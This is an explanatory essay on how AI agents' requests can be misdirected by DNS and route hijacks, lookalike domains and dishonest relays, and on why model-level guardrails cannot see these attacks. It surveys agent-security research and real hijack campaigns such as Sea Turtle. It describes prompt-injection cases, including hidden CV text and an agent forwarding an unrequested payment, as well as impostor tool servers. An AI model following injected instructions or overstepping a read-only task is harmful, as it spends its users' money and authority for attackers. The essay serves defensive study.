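# Can an aligned AI agent be misdirected? Hijacked names, hijacked routes and lookalike domains

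## How does an agent get from a name to a machine?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output causes actions such as web requests, payments or shell commands. Most of these actions start from a name, such as a web address, the name of a software package or a service endpoint. Other systems turn the name into a particular machine, and attackers were tampering with those systems long before language models were connected to them. They have changed domain records, announced false network routes and registered names that differ from a well-known one by a single letter. An agent is misdirected when its request reaches a different party from the one the user or the agent intended. This can happen without any fault in the model, because the model only supplies the name, and computers run by other people determine where it leads.

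Suppose the owner of a small printing firm tells an agent to pay an invoice from the firm's paper supplier. The invoice, a PDF, lists the supplier's payment page as pay.example.com. Many decisions affect whether the payment reaches the supplier's bank account, and the agent makes very few of them.

### Names, addresses and routes

In *A note on Inter-Network Naming, Addressing, and Routing*, Shoch (1978) proposed a distinction that engineers still use. A name identifies the thing somebody wants, an address gives its location, and a route is the way to get there. In his telephone example, a caller looks up a person's number in the phone book and dials it, and the telephone network builds a path to that number. Two calls in a row may take different paths.

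The caller looks up the number for a name only when they need it, and the network finds a path to that number only when they dial. Shoch saw this delay as a gain in flexibility, since a business can move to a new number and keep its name. The drawback is that the destination can change between one request and the next while the name stays the same.

In *On the Naming and Binding of Network Destinations* (1993, first published in 1982), Saltzer kept Shoch's definitions but thought three terms were too few. He listed four kinds of thing: services, the computers that run them, the points where those computers attach to a network, and the paths between those points. A binding links each to the next. The supplier's payment service runs on some server, the server attaches to the network at some address, and some path leads there from the printing firm. Any of these links can change while the others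 stay the same.

A network can keep a table showing that a service named "Lockheed DIALOG" is running on node 5, and an operator can edit that entry when the service moves. But Saltzer also pointed out that no such table records which service the name refers to. That link is recorded in user programs, documentation, "scribbled notes and advertising copy". Similarly, records on the internet connect pay.example.com to a machine, but only the invoice, some old emails and the owner's memory connect that name to the company that delivers the paper.

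### The model writes the name

A language model by itself only produces text. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI model host Hugging Face, explains that a model can express the intent to use a tool but needs a harness to carry it out. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that executes its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a structured output of the model, such as "open this address" or "install this package". Hugging Face separates the harness from the "scaffolding" of instructions and tool descriptions, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words for the same thing. Here, "harness" means everything in the agent except the model, because the narrower distinction isn't needed to trace how an agent gets from a name to a machine.

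The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness sends the model the owner's instruction, the text of the invoice and a description of the available tools. The model returns a tool call to open pay.example.com. The harness opens the page, adds its text to the conversation and runs the model again. The model then returns another tool call, perhaps to fill in the payment form. The loop continues until the model makes no more tool calls or the harness stops it.

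The model makes the first decision when it chooses a name. In the easy case, it copies the address from the invoice. It could also take one from an email or a search result, or produce one from what it learned in training.

Some harnesses restrict which addresses an agent can open. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation describes a tool that lets Claude models read web pages, but only at addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those in the user's messages or earlier search results. Anthropic says that a model free to construct addresses could leak private data through them. The rule also stops the model from opening an address it has invented, but it doesn't help if the wrong address arrived with the invoice. Developers can add a list of permitted domains, which would help if the list was written with the right supplier in mind.

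### The resolver finds a number

Computers on the internet reach one another by number, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as pay.example.com into those numbers. Before DNS, one office kept the names and numbers of all hosts in a single file, and every machine fetched a copy. *Domain names* (Mockapetris, 1987) describes the replacement, a tree-shaped database in which each organisation maintains its own part.

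The program that searches the tree is a resolver. If it has no stored answer for pay.example.com, the search goes roughly like this:

1. The resolver asks one of the root servers, whose addresses it has from a configuration file. The root server refers it to the servers for com.
2. A server for com refers it to the servers that hold the records for example.com.
3. One of those servers returns the number, say 192.0.2.10.

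Several parties influence that number. The operators of the root and of com decide which server the resolver asks next. The supplier, or more likely the company that manages its domain, sets the final record. The harness seldom runs the search itself. Mockapetris describes a "stub" resolver, a small program that holds only a list of servers and hands the whole question to one of them. An internet provider, an employer or a cloud company may run that server, and whoever runs it can return a different number. With a tool like Anthropic's, the company's own service retrieves the page, so the lookup happens there rather than on the printing firm's network.

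Resolvers also store answers for as long as the record's owner specifies. Mockapetris wrote that a resolver should assume a stored answer is "good enough for normal use", and his design prioritized having some answer over having a perfectly current one. Two agents that look up the same name in the same minute can therefore receive different IP addresses even when nothing is wrong.

Under the 1987 DNS design, a resolver is supposed to check that a response matches its query, but this doesn't show whether the IP address in the response is correct. A later extension, DNSSEC, lets domain owners sign their records so that a resolver can detect a forgery, but it protects only the domains whose owners use it.

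None of this reaches the model. In the example that Anthropic prints, the tool call contains the web address as text, and the result contains the same address, the content of the page and the time of retrieval. There is no field for the number. It is doubtful that one would help much, since businesses change servers for perfectly good reasons and the model would have nothing to compare 192.0.2.10 with. (A model with a shell tool could look the number up by running a command. In an ordinary fetch it has no particular reason to.)

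### Other networks carry the request

The harness's computer now sends the request in packets, each addressed to 192.0.2.10. The internet consists of many thousands of separately managed networks, and the packets usually cross several. The networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and they use this information to direct the packets. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006) is the current standard, and a draft revision (Rekhter, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol's function in the same terms.

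The network that hosts the supplier's server announces to neighbouring networks that it can reach a block of addresses that includes 192.0.2.10. A neighbour that adopts this route may announce it to its own neighbours, along with the list of networks the route passes through. A network that receives several routes to the same block picks one according to its own preferences. The full path therefore results from each network's separate choice, and it can change at any time.

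The standard assumes that a router forwards a packet solely on the destination address in its header, so neither the name pay.example.com nor the payment the packet carries affects where it goes. The basic protocol does not require a network to prove that it holds the addresses it announces, though operators can add such a check and many have.

The model gets no information about the route, and neither does the harness or a person at a browser. Saltzer had already noted that routing can do its part "without anyone noticing it".

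### The server presents a certificate

Some machine answers at 192.0.2.10. If the web address begins with https, the machine must first present a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain name. The networking software in the harness checks that the certificate is for pay.example.com, is in date and was signed by an authority on its trusted list, and that the machine holds the matching key. It encrypts and sends the request only if all these checks pass.

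DNS and BGP deliver the packets to whoever answers at an IP address, and the certificate ties that party to the name the harness started from. An impostor at 192.0.2.10 would normally have no valid certificate for pay.example.com, so the connection would fail.

Much then depends on how an authority decides who may have a certificate. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and makers of browsers and similar software, sets the rules in its *Latest Baseline Requirements*. An applicant has to demonstrate control of the domain. In two of the permitted methods, the authority gives the applicant a random value to publish, either in a DNS record for the domain or in a file at a set place on the website. The applicant passes if the authority finds the value there.

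The authority looks for the value through DNS and BGP, the same systems whose answers the certificate is supposed to confirm, and attackers have obtained valid certificates during hijacks. The Forum therefore makes authorities repeat the check from distant places, because a false route may not fool observers everywhere. Since 15 June 2026 an authority has needed at least four remote vantage points, no two within 500 kilometres of each other, and from 15 December 2026 it needs five. At most one of the four or five may fail to confirm the result, and those that confirm it must be in at least two of the world regions defined by the internet's address registries. Since March 2026 authorities have also had to validate DNSSEC signatures during these checks. Together these rules should make it considerably harder to get a certificate by deceiving one authority through one network. They help less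 against someone who has taken over the domain's real records, because every vantage point would then find the same planted value.

The authority also does not repeat its check each time an agent connects. A certificate issued today can last 200 days, and the authority can base it on a domain check completed up to 200 days earlier, so the harness could be relying on a check more than a year old. The CA/Browser Forum is shortening both periods in stages, to 47 days for certificates and 10 days for the reuse of checks by March 2029.

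The most basic kind of certificate also doesn't identify the company. Before putting an organisation's name in a certificate, the authority must separately verify the organisation's identity and address, for instance with a government agency or through a site visit. Without that check, the certificate confirms only control of the domain. Someone who registers a lookalike domain, meaning one registered to be mistaken for another, can get a valid certificate for it because they control it. Under the Requirements as of June 2026, authorities must examine "High Risk" requests more closely, but the CA/Browser Forum lists a change dated 2 December 2026 that removes the high-risk language.

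The model receives no direct information about the certificate, only a page or an error. The error may not identify the cause. The published list of error codes for Anthropic's tool has one for an address it could not fetch, but no separate code for a failed lookup or a bad certificate.

### The page comes back as text

The model finally receives the text of a page, which may not be the supplier's. The text may also not be exactly what the server sent. Anthropic notes that its tool stores pages and may return an older copy, and that in the newer version the model can write code to filter a page before reading it. The tool can only read pages, so to pay the invoice the agent would need a browser tool or a payment tool, whose requests depend on names in the same way.

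Then the model reports that it has paid the invoice. In its guide to testing agents, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the model wrote and received, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. In its example, an agent writes "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation. For the printing firm, it depends on whether the money is in the supplier's account.

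Model-level guardrails are safeguards that work on what the model reads and writes: refusal training, safety instructions, and classifiers on inputs and outputs. They have the same information as the model, which is the address as text and the contents of the page.

Shoch described how a sender can respond when a message does not get through, by trying another route, then another address, and finally another name. An agent can do something similar after an error, for example by searching for the supplier's payment page under a different name, though it may then pick a wrong one. But the procedure starts only after a visible failure, so an agent that receives a convincing page from the wrong machine has no reason to try again.

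### Packages and tools have names too

Web addresses are the most familiar case, but agents look up other kinds of names too. Suppose the agent needs extra software to read the PDF, and the model issues a tool call to install a package by name. The installer first uses DNS to find the package registry, a public library of software such as PyPI for the Python language. It then sends the package's name to the registry, which looks it up in its own table. Shoch described a similar two-step lookup by telephone, in which the caller looks up "information" in the phone book, dials 411, and gives the operator a second name to find.

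A separate authority, the registry, controls the second lookup. It decides who may hold a name, and the holder decides which files the installer gets. A valid certificate shows that the files came from the registry, but not who uploaded them.

Tools can work the same way. A harness may learn from a registry or a configuration file which tools exist and which endpoint each one runs at, while the model gets a name and a description. Saltzer's advice fits all of these cases. He thought it unhelpful to argue over whether an identifier is a name or an address, and preferred to ask where its binding is recorded and what it is bound to there. For an agent, one would also want to ask who can change that record.

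### Where the request can go astray

The printing firm's payment can end up with the wrong party, or go wrong on its way to the right one, at four places.

1. The agent uses a wrong name. The invoice was forged and gives a lookalike domain, or the model produced an address that the supplier never registered. Every later step then works as designed, and the certificate is valid for the wrong name. This is the link that Saltzer found in no table, so there is no record for the harness to check unless somebody has made one.

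2. The right name gets a wrong address. Somebody has changed the supplier's domain records, or a resolver gives a false answer. This is a DNS hijack. The text of the tool call is correct down to the last letter, and the certificate check is the main thing standing in the way.

3. A network diverts traffic for the right address. In a route hijack, a false BGP announcement draws the packets to the wrong network. Name and number are both correct, and again the harness depends on the certificate.

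4. An intermediary alters the exchange. Some agents reach their model through a relay, a service that passes requests between an agent and a model provider and can read and change them. The harness connects to the relay on purpose, so the relay's certificate is in order. A dishonest relay could change the payment address in the tool call after the model has written it, and the harness would open the altered address as if the model had chosen it.

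## Why can a wrong address turn a well-aligned model's action into a harmful one?

An action's effect depends on its content and on who receives it, but the text of a tool call determines only the content. Suppose the printing firm's agent reads a genuine invoice, and the model writes a tool call to pay the supplier $400 through pay.example.com. If a thief has taken over the supplier's domain records and obtained a certificate that the harness accepts, the same call pays the thief instead.

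Nothing here would trigger a model-level guardrail. The owner's instruction is reasonable, the invoice is real and the address is correct, so a well-behaved model should pay. If the owner had told it to send the firm's money to a thief, a well-trained model would presumably have refused, and a classifier might have flagged the instruction.

### Same text, same verdict

Suppose a guardrail decides whether to allow or block a tool call using only the text the model has read and written by the time it issues the call. That text includes the system prompt, the owner's instruction, the invoice, earlier pages and any stored memory. If the text is identical in an honest situation and a misdirected one, the guardrail makes the same decision in both, because it always returns the same output for the same input. It either allows both calls, and the thief gets the money in the misdirected situation,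 or blocks both, and the supplier goes unpaid even in the honest one.

It doesn't matter whether G is a list of banned phrases or the most capable model in existence. If G makes random choices, it blocks both calls with the same probability. Further safety training changes G but not x.

In practice, the inputs for honest and misdirected calls may differ a little, but a weaker version of the argument still holds. Total variation distance measures how much two distributions of text differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The share of misdirected calls that G blocks can exceed the share of honest calls it blocks by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.05, a guardrail that blocks 0.1% of honest calls will block at most 5.1% of misdirected ones.

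*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) contains the closest published argument to this one. Chu divides an agent into seven layers, including the model, its memory, its tools and the surrounding ecosystem of packages and servers. The proposition is that a defence that reads only one layer gives no protection against an attack whose payload lies entirely in another, because the payload changes nothing the defence reads. Chu considers the assumption realistic because most deployed defences read a single layer. The other condition, that the payload lies entirely in a different layer, is harder to meet for a hijacked name, because the false server usually sends something back, and from then on part of the attack is in the text.

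Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved a different kind of limit in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a model can produce every finite string, a guard that blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all permitted ones exists exactly when an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. No algorithm can do this for some policies, such as a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action. Setting a maximum output length removes that obstacle in principle, because the forbidden outputs then form a finite list. A maximum length would not help the printing firm, because its guardrail lacks a fact rather than facing a difficult computation. Amer and colleagues treat a policy as a fixed set of strings, but the firm's payment call is harmless on Monday and harmful on Tuesday even though the string is the same.

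*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor which checks permissions, but sees neither the content nor the quantity of what an agent sends, cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorized and open to outside observers. The paper proposes adding content monitoring to the permission checks. A model-level guardrail has the opposite problem, since it already has the content but would need the destination added.

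### What it would cost to block both

A cautious operator who blocks every visit that could be misdirected will mostly block good visits if misdirection is rare. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a company's agents make a million visits a year to payment pages and ten are misdirected. A guardrail that cannot tell the visits apart and blocks them all stops ten bad visits and 999,990 good ones, or 99,999 good visits for every bad one. Blocking a random tenth of the visits gives the same ratio, because on average it stops one bad visit and 99,999 good ones.

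Suppose each blocked visit costs $5 of an employee's time, because the employee has to confirm the details by phone and pay by hand. Blocking every visit then costs about $5 million a year and, if a typical theft is $400, saves $4,000. In general, blocking saves money only if pL is greater than (1 − p)c, where p is the chance that a visit is misdirected, L is the loss from a misdirected visit and c is the cost of blocking an honest one. Here, L would have to be almost $500,000.

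The amount of a payment is in the text, though, so a rule can use it. Sending every payment above half a million dollars to an employee for review would be reasonable on these numbers, even though the rule can't identify which payments are misdirected. The review helps because the employee phones the supplier and gets information the model didn't have, which they wouldn't get by opening the same page.

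Better evidence changes this calculation considerably. A check outside the model might flag nine of the ten misdirected visits and one in 10,000 honest visits. It would raise about 100 false alarms a year, roughly 11 for each theft it stops. The false alarms would cost $500, and stopping the thefts would save $3,600. If the check instead flagged one in 1,000 honest visits, the false alarms would cost $5,000 and the check would lose money.

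### Where the argument stops

The argument above assumes that the two inputs are the same or nearly so, which isn't true with a lookalike domain. If the forged invoice contains pay.examp1e.com, the text shows the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and a model or a classifier could flag it. Either could also flag an address that the model has invented. Experiments would have to show whether models do notice such things, but the argument gives no reason why they couldn't.

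The false server's replies may also give it away, although an impostor may reply just as the real server would. A payment page that asks for the firm's email password, or shows an invoice number that doesn't match, gives the model new text, so x(m) no longer equals x(h). How much this helps depends on when the harm happens. An agent that reads a page before paying has a chance to stop, but one that sends an access key or a confidential file with its first request has already done the damage when the reply arrives.

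An experiment in *ProbeID* (2026) suggests that a false server can return wrong values without being noticed. Agents worked through 16 tasks with tools that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Impostors stood in for the genuine tool servers, and the experimenters sent each call again to the genuine server to compare the answers. When the impostors had turned malicious, 93 of 1,476 calls returned wrong values, and 15 of the 16 tasks were affected. A measure of whether the tasks appeared complete did not detect these errors.

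The experimenters then had the harness test each tool on questions with known answers before trusting it. Calls with wrong values fell to 20 of 1,159 and affected tasks to nine, while the harness refused 102 calls. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test questions didn't cover the part that had changed. The improvement came from evidence the harness collected, as with a certificate check.

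Amer and colleagues favour this sort of control at the boundary of the system. They show that a monitor that observes every action of a running program, and can block any of them, can enforce a ban on a specified set of actions without error. The result applies to hijacked names only if the monitor can identify who is at the other end. If it records only "open pay.example.com", it is no better able than the model to detect a hijack.

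### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on somebody else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there stored usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so its operators gave it permission to write to that directory. The compiler also let users name a file for their debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the debugging output to replace the billing records.

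Hardy considered having the compiler check file names but gave up on the idea. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and banning only the billing file would have left every other sensitive file in SYSX exposed. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the operators gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the user and the operators, with no way to indicate which authority it was using for a particular file.

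The agent that pays a thief through a hijacked name is in a similar position, since it follows its instructions but uses real authority for a stranger's benefit. The cause is different, though. At Tymshare the fault was in the permission, and the name led to the file it was supposed to. The printing firm's owner did authorize a payment to the supplier, but the hijacked name directs it to the thief.

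Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and also authorizes its holder to write there. A compiler with capabilities doesn't need textual file names. An agent could have something similar for its regular suppliers, such as a stored cryptographic key that only the supplier's server can match. A false DNS answer would then lead to a failed connection. But somebody still has to store the right key first, and for a new supplier the agent tends to have only a name on a PDF.

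### Misdirection is not prompt injection

Most writing on attacks against agents is about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's model to approve it. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because they process both instructions and data as text to continue. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains a request for payment. The agent passes that request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment service accepts the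 valid credential it receives.

In that example, the attacker's text leads the agent to make a payment the user never asked for. With a hijacked name, the user wanted the payment, but it reaches the wrong party. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) counts something as an indirect prompt injection only if the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the action doesn't serve the user's objective. A recipe website's instruction to bake at 350°F isn't an injection, because the user wants to bake. The owner likewise wants to pay the supplier's invoice, so the hijacked payment isn't an injection under this definition.

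Misdirection can also deliver an injection, because the attacker writes the page that the wrong server returns and can put instructions in it. Guardrails might detect those instructions, so an attacker may prefer to supply false facts.

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) compares the two approaches in a restaurant example. A user asks for noodles from the highest-rated restaurant, and a dishonest merchant controls one field of its own listing. If the merchant uses that field to tell the agent to ignore other restaurants, a guardrail blocks the resulting purchase. If the merchant enters a false platform rating of 4.9 instead, the agent picks that restaurant over a better one, and the guardrail approves the purchase because it is consistent with the information the agent has. Across six sets of benchmark tasks, attacks adapted to the agent succeeded 84.7% of the time on average. A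 screening step that checked whether each part of a reply came from a source entitled to make that claim reduced this to 2.3%.

Screening by source is promising, but a hijacked name can make the source information wrong. If the harness attributes a page to the supplier because it came from the supplier's address, the screener will trust a thief's account number as much as it trusts the supplier. Kariyappa and colleagues limit their attacker to one component of a reply, whereas a false server may write all of it. David C recommends that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule also depends on identifying the source correctly, because an impostor at the supplier's address would get whatever privileges the supplier has.

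### What agent-security research assumes about the network

Researchers who test defences against prompt injection usually assume the network is secure, and some say so. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that learns from an agent's past runs which sequences of actions are normal and where the values in them came from. It checks doubtful actions against a list of known values from trusted sources. If that doesn't settle the matter, a language model compares the action with the user's request. The system blocked 94.3% of successful injections on two benchmarks and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. The paper's threat model assumes that retrieved content reaches the agent "without tampering", and puts man-in-the-middle attacks and DNS spoofing out of scope.

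That is a sensible way to study injection, since an experiment has to hold something fixed. But the 94.3% doesn't cover the printing firm's hijacked supplier. The hijacked payment would probably pass all three checks, because its sequence of actions is normal, its address is known and comes from a trusted source, and its purpose matches the request.

Other papers have a similar scope. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), which studies websites that infer what an agent's user is doing, excludes attackers who can watch traffic from an internet provider or a DNS resolver. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) lists server spoofing, in which users are redirected to a malicious server. It gives neighbouring threats a category from OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, but puts a dash for this one. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) sorts 284 attacks from 98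 sources into eight classes. None of the classes is for hijacked names or routes, although the one for attacks on tools might include an impostor tool server.

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reports 33 vulnerabilities on three platforms where agents buy and sell. It separates "semantic" attacks, whose success depends on the model, from "structural" attacks, which succeed whatever model the agent runs. A defence outside the model reduced the success of four of the five structural classes to zero but could only warn about the fifth. Hijacking a correct name looks structural in this sense, at least when the false server's replies are convincing. However, the paper's network attacker can only read traffic and logs, not redirect anything.

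The framework of Siu and colleagues could cover misdirection if it added a function that establishes who receives an action's output. They define security as a relation between an action and its context, which includes the state of external systems. One of their conditions is that information may flow only to permitted recipients, which a payment to a thief would violate. To check the conditions, they posit five ideal functions that identify, for example, which inputs caused an action and where those inputs came from. None of the five identifies the recipient, so a defence built to the framework could check that the supplier's name is permitted and approve a payment that goes to a thief.

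### Would intent-to-execution integrity cover a hijacked name?

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that the field needs a definition of correct behaviour that covers everything from the user's words to the agent's effects on the world. They compare an agent to a compiler, which turns a program into machine instructions and should preserve its meaning. Their definition has four parts.

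- Instruction Integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user, or to content that the user told the agent to follow.
- Data Flow Integrity: sensitive data doesn't go to unauthorized destinations.
- Judgment Integrity: irrelevant material in untrusted content doesn't change the agent's decisions. In their notation J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where q is the user's request, d the content and δ an addition that leaves the correct answer unchanged.
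- Tool Integrity: every skill, plugin or script keeps to its documented behaviour, without hidden effects such as "contacting unadvertised network endpoints".

The hijacked payment satisfies Instruction Integrity, because the owner asked for it. It also satisfies Judgment Integrity, because when the model decides to pay, nobody has added anything to the content it has read. If the false page later shows a different account number, that number is relevant to the payment, so Judgment Integrity doesn't apply to it.

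This attack doesn't seem to fit even Tool Integrity, which looks like the best candidate because the thief's server is an endpoint that nobody advertised. The browser tool behaved as documented when it looked up the name it received and connected to the address that came back. The false address came from a resolver or a domain record, neither of which is a skill, plugin or script.

Whether the hijack violates Data Flow Integrity depends on what "destination" means. If it means the name in the tool call, the payment details went to an authorized destination. If it means the party that received them, the hijack is a violation, but enforcing the property would require a way to identify that party. Qu and colleagues seem to mean the name. They write that restricting email recipients to a trusted list makes it impossible for an attacker to send private data to addresses the attacker controls,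 which is true only while mail sent to the names on the list reaches their owners.

On that reading, all four properties can hold while the money goes to a thief. Yet Qu and colleagues claim that the four are jointly sufficient. They argue that at each step an agent reasons, constructs an action or runs a component that carries the action out, and that the properties block every way an attacker could corrupt one of these. Their argument doesn't cover what happens to the request on the network after it leaves the component. The hijacked payment clearly violates their overall aim, that effects should match the user's intent. Meeting that aim would require a fifth condition, that the party receiving an action is the one the user meant. They found that none of the 11 defences they reviewed fully provides even the existing four.

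### Is this a failure of alignment?

An alignment researcher could fairly object that this is ordinary network security. The model did what its user wanted, and people have been losing money to fake websites for decades.

The objection is right about the cause, because when the inputs match, no change to the model's values or training would help. Calling the result misalignment would send people to fix the wrong component. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made a related point about misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email is an ordinary email, and the harm is in a linked page that the model never reads, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Their user is dishonest and hides the purpose, while the printing firm's owner is honest and doesn't know the recipient either. They said their argument applies less strongly outside misuse.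 A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, held that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it. For misdirection the division is fairly clear, because a model has evidence of a problem when the name is a lookalike or the reply is odd, but none when the name is right and the reply is plausible.

The objection can't support the step from "the model is aligned" to "the agent is safe". If a company tests a model's refusals, finds them excellent and connects the model to a payment tool, it has learned about G but not about where names lead. Its tests may never reveal that gap. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that the definition of agent security determines which violations an evaluation can observe. A benchmark that scores tool calls by their text would count the payment to the thief as a success.

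An employee who finds the supplier's page slightly strange can phone the supplier, but an agent might process hundreds of invoices before anyone reads a bank statement. The protections built for browsers still apply to agents, but the harness has to use them. For instance, a certificate check protects the payment only if the harness stops the attempt when the check fails, instead of sending the model to look for another way to pay.

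## What has happened when domain name records were hijacked?

The known hijacks of domain records mostly affected people and update programs rather than AI agents, but they give a fair idea of what victims could see, how long the hijacks lasted and which protections worked.

A domain's owner rents the name through a registrar, such as Name.com or Namecheap. The registrar passes changes to the domain's records to a registry, which runs an ending such as .com and refers resolvers to the name servers the owner has chosen. In April 2019 Adamitis, Maynor and colleagues at Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, listed four places where an attacker could change the records: the owner's account, the registrar, the registry and the root servers. Each exposes more domains than the one before. A stolen password for the paper supplier's account puts one company at risk, while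 a stolen key that a registrar uses to send changes to the registry endangers all of the registrar's customers. Talos knew of no case of tampering with the root servers.

### Sea Turtle and DNSpionage

Talos described an espionage campaign it called Sea Turtle, which probably began in January 2017 and was still going when Talos wrote about it. The attackers had compromised at least 40 organisations in 13 countries. Their targets were foreign ministries, military organisations, intelligence agencies and energy companies, almost all in the Middle East and North Africa. Many of the 40 were registrars, telecoms companies and internet providers that the attackers broke into to reach those targets. Talos had high confidence that a state was behind the campaign.

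In a typical hijack, the attackers changed the records that list a domain's name servers. Resolvers then queried a name server the attackers ran, which returned the address of a machine imitating one of the organisation's login pages. The attackers captured any password an employee entered there, and the machine passed the employee on to the real service. The hijacks lasted from a couple of minutes to a couple of days.

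The employees saw the correct address in their browsers. They also saw the usual padlock, because the attackers had obtained certificates for the hijacked names from recognised authorities. In some later attacks, the attackers used certificates stolen from the organisations. According to Adamitis and colleagues, the only sign of the attack was a brief lag between entering the password and reaching the service. Network staff also had little to find afterwards, because the attackers logged in with genuine passwords.

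Attackers also compromised organisations with expertise in DNS. Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports the core of the domain name system, disclosed that attackers had briefly hijacked its internal DNS after compromising its registrar. Netnod, a Swedish organisation that runs internet infrastructure, also confirmed a break-in. The attackers changed one of Netnod's records and collected passwords from people who administer domains under .sa, Saudi Arabia's domain ending. They also got into the organisation responsible for Armenia's .am, which would have let them hijack any domain under it.

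Talos had reported another campaign, DNSpionage, in November 2018, which redirected the domains of a Lebanese airline and of government bodies in Lebanon and the United Arab Emirates. The two campaigns looked similar to victims, but the researchers had high confidence that they were independent. Talos considered the Sea Turtle group the more serious threat because it attacked registrars and registries more aggressively.

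In January 2019, after attackers tampered with domains belonging to several US federal agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive, *ED 19-01*. It gave agencies ten business days to check that their public DNS records pointed to the intended locations, change the passwords on every account that could edit those records, and add a second login factor to those accounts. CISA also began sending agencies lists of new certificates for their domains, taken from public logs, so that they could look for any they had not requested.

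The record check could find only hijacks still in progress. CISA said agencies did not have to search for past ones, so an agency whose mail had gone through an attacker's server for an afternoon in 2018 could have passed. The certificate logs are more useful for finding past hijacks, because a certificate obtained during a short hijack stays in the log after the owner has restored the records.

CISA also warned that the danger continues after the redirection ends, because the attacker can still use whatever was collected. When people are redirected, that is mostly passwords. An agent may send an access key with each request, so one that makes a request every few seconds could expose its key during even the shortest of the Sea Turtle hijacks.

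It's hard to say what ended the campaign, or whether publicity helped at all. In July 2019, Adamitis and Rascagneres reported in *Sea Turtle keeps on swimming* that the group had apparently regrouped after the first report and was using new infrastructure. CISA retired its directive in early 2026. According to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* (2026), the agency concluded that the directive had met its objectives and that changes in practice had made it obsolete. That may be true of federal agencies, but attackers were still taking over other people's domains later that year.

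### Twelve cryptocurrency sites in two days

On 30 and 31 October 2026, visitors to at least 12 cryptocurrency sites reached pages designed to empty their wallets, even though they had used the correct addresses. CircleID's *DNS Hijacking Campaign Targets 12 Cryptocurrency Sites as Registrar-Level Compromise Investigated* reports that Blockaid, a blockchain security firm, first warned about Flap, where people launch new tokens, and Kintsu, a decentralized finance service. Blockaid then found the same wallet-draining toolkit on ten more sites. The false pages asked visitors to approve a transaction, much as the real ones would have. The attackers didn't need to break into any blockchain, because the approved transaction sent them the visitors' assets.

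Kintsu said somebody had hijacked its domain at the registrar, and called the attack a supply-chain compromise beyond its control. It had registered the domain through Vercel, a web-hosting company that sells domains in partnership with Name.com. Kintsu got its site back but warned that some visitors might still reach the false one for a while, because resolvers had stored the wrong answer. Flap sensibly sent its users to a different domain in the meantime, but this required them to trust an unfamiliar name during an attack.

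When CircleID reported on 31 October, nobody had confirmed how the attackers got in or whether all 12 cases had the same cause. The cause was still unclear on 2 November, when Vercel published a notice. According to Basis Desk's *Name.com Probes Domain Hijacks Targeting 10 DeFi Front Ends* (2026), an AI-written news item that summarises the notice, Vercel had identified 10 affected domains connected to its platform, and Name.com had restored them all but was still investigating. Vercel didn't name the domains, so they may not all be among Blockaid's 12.

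In several other recent cases the attacker deceived a registrar's staff. Across Protocol, which moves assets between blockchains, lost control of its domain in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Across Says Attack Targeting Namecheap Led to Domain Takeover* (2026) reports that, according to Across, the attacker used social engineering against the registrar Namecheap. Across took its website offline, recovered the domain and promised to compensate affected users. Parameter, a cryptocurrency news site, describes a similar attack in March on Steakhouse Financial, in which somebody manipulated support staff at the hosting company OVH.

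Visitors to a wallet-draining page can still avoid the theft, because the wallet normally asks them to approve each transaction, and some will read the request and stop. A program running unattended may have no such approval step.

### Update programs that reached the wrong server

Like an agent, an update program starts by itself, looks up a name, fetches something from the machine that answers and acts on it, often with permission to change the whole computer. It has no language model to persuade, so if a false server can make it do harm, the program's checks are at fault.

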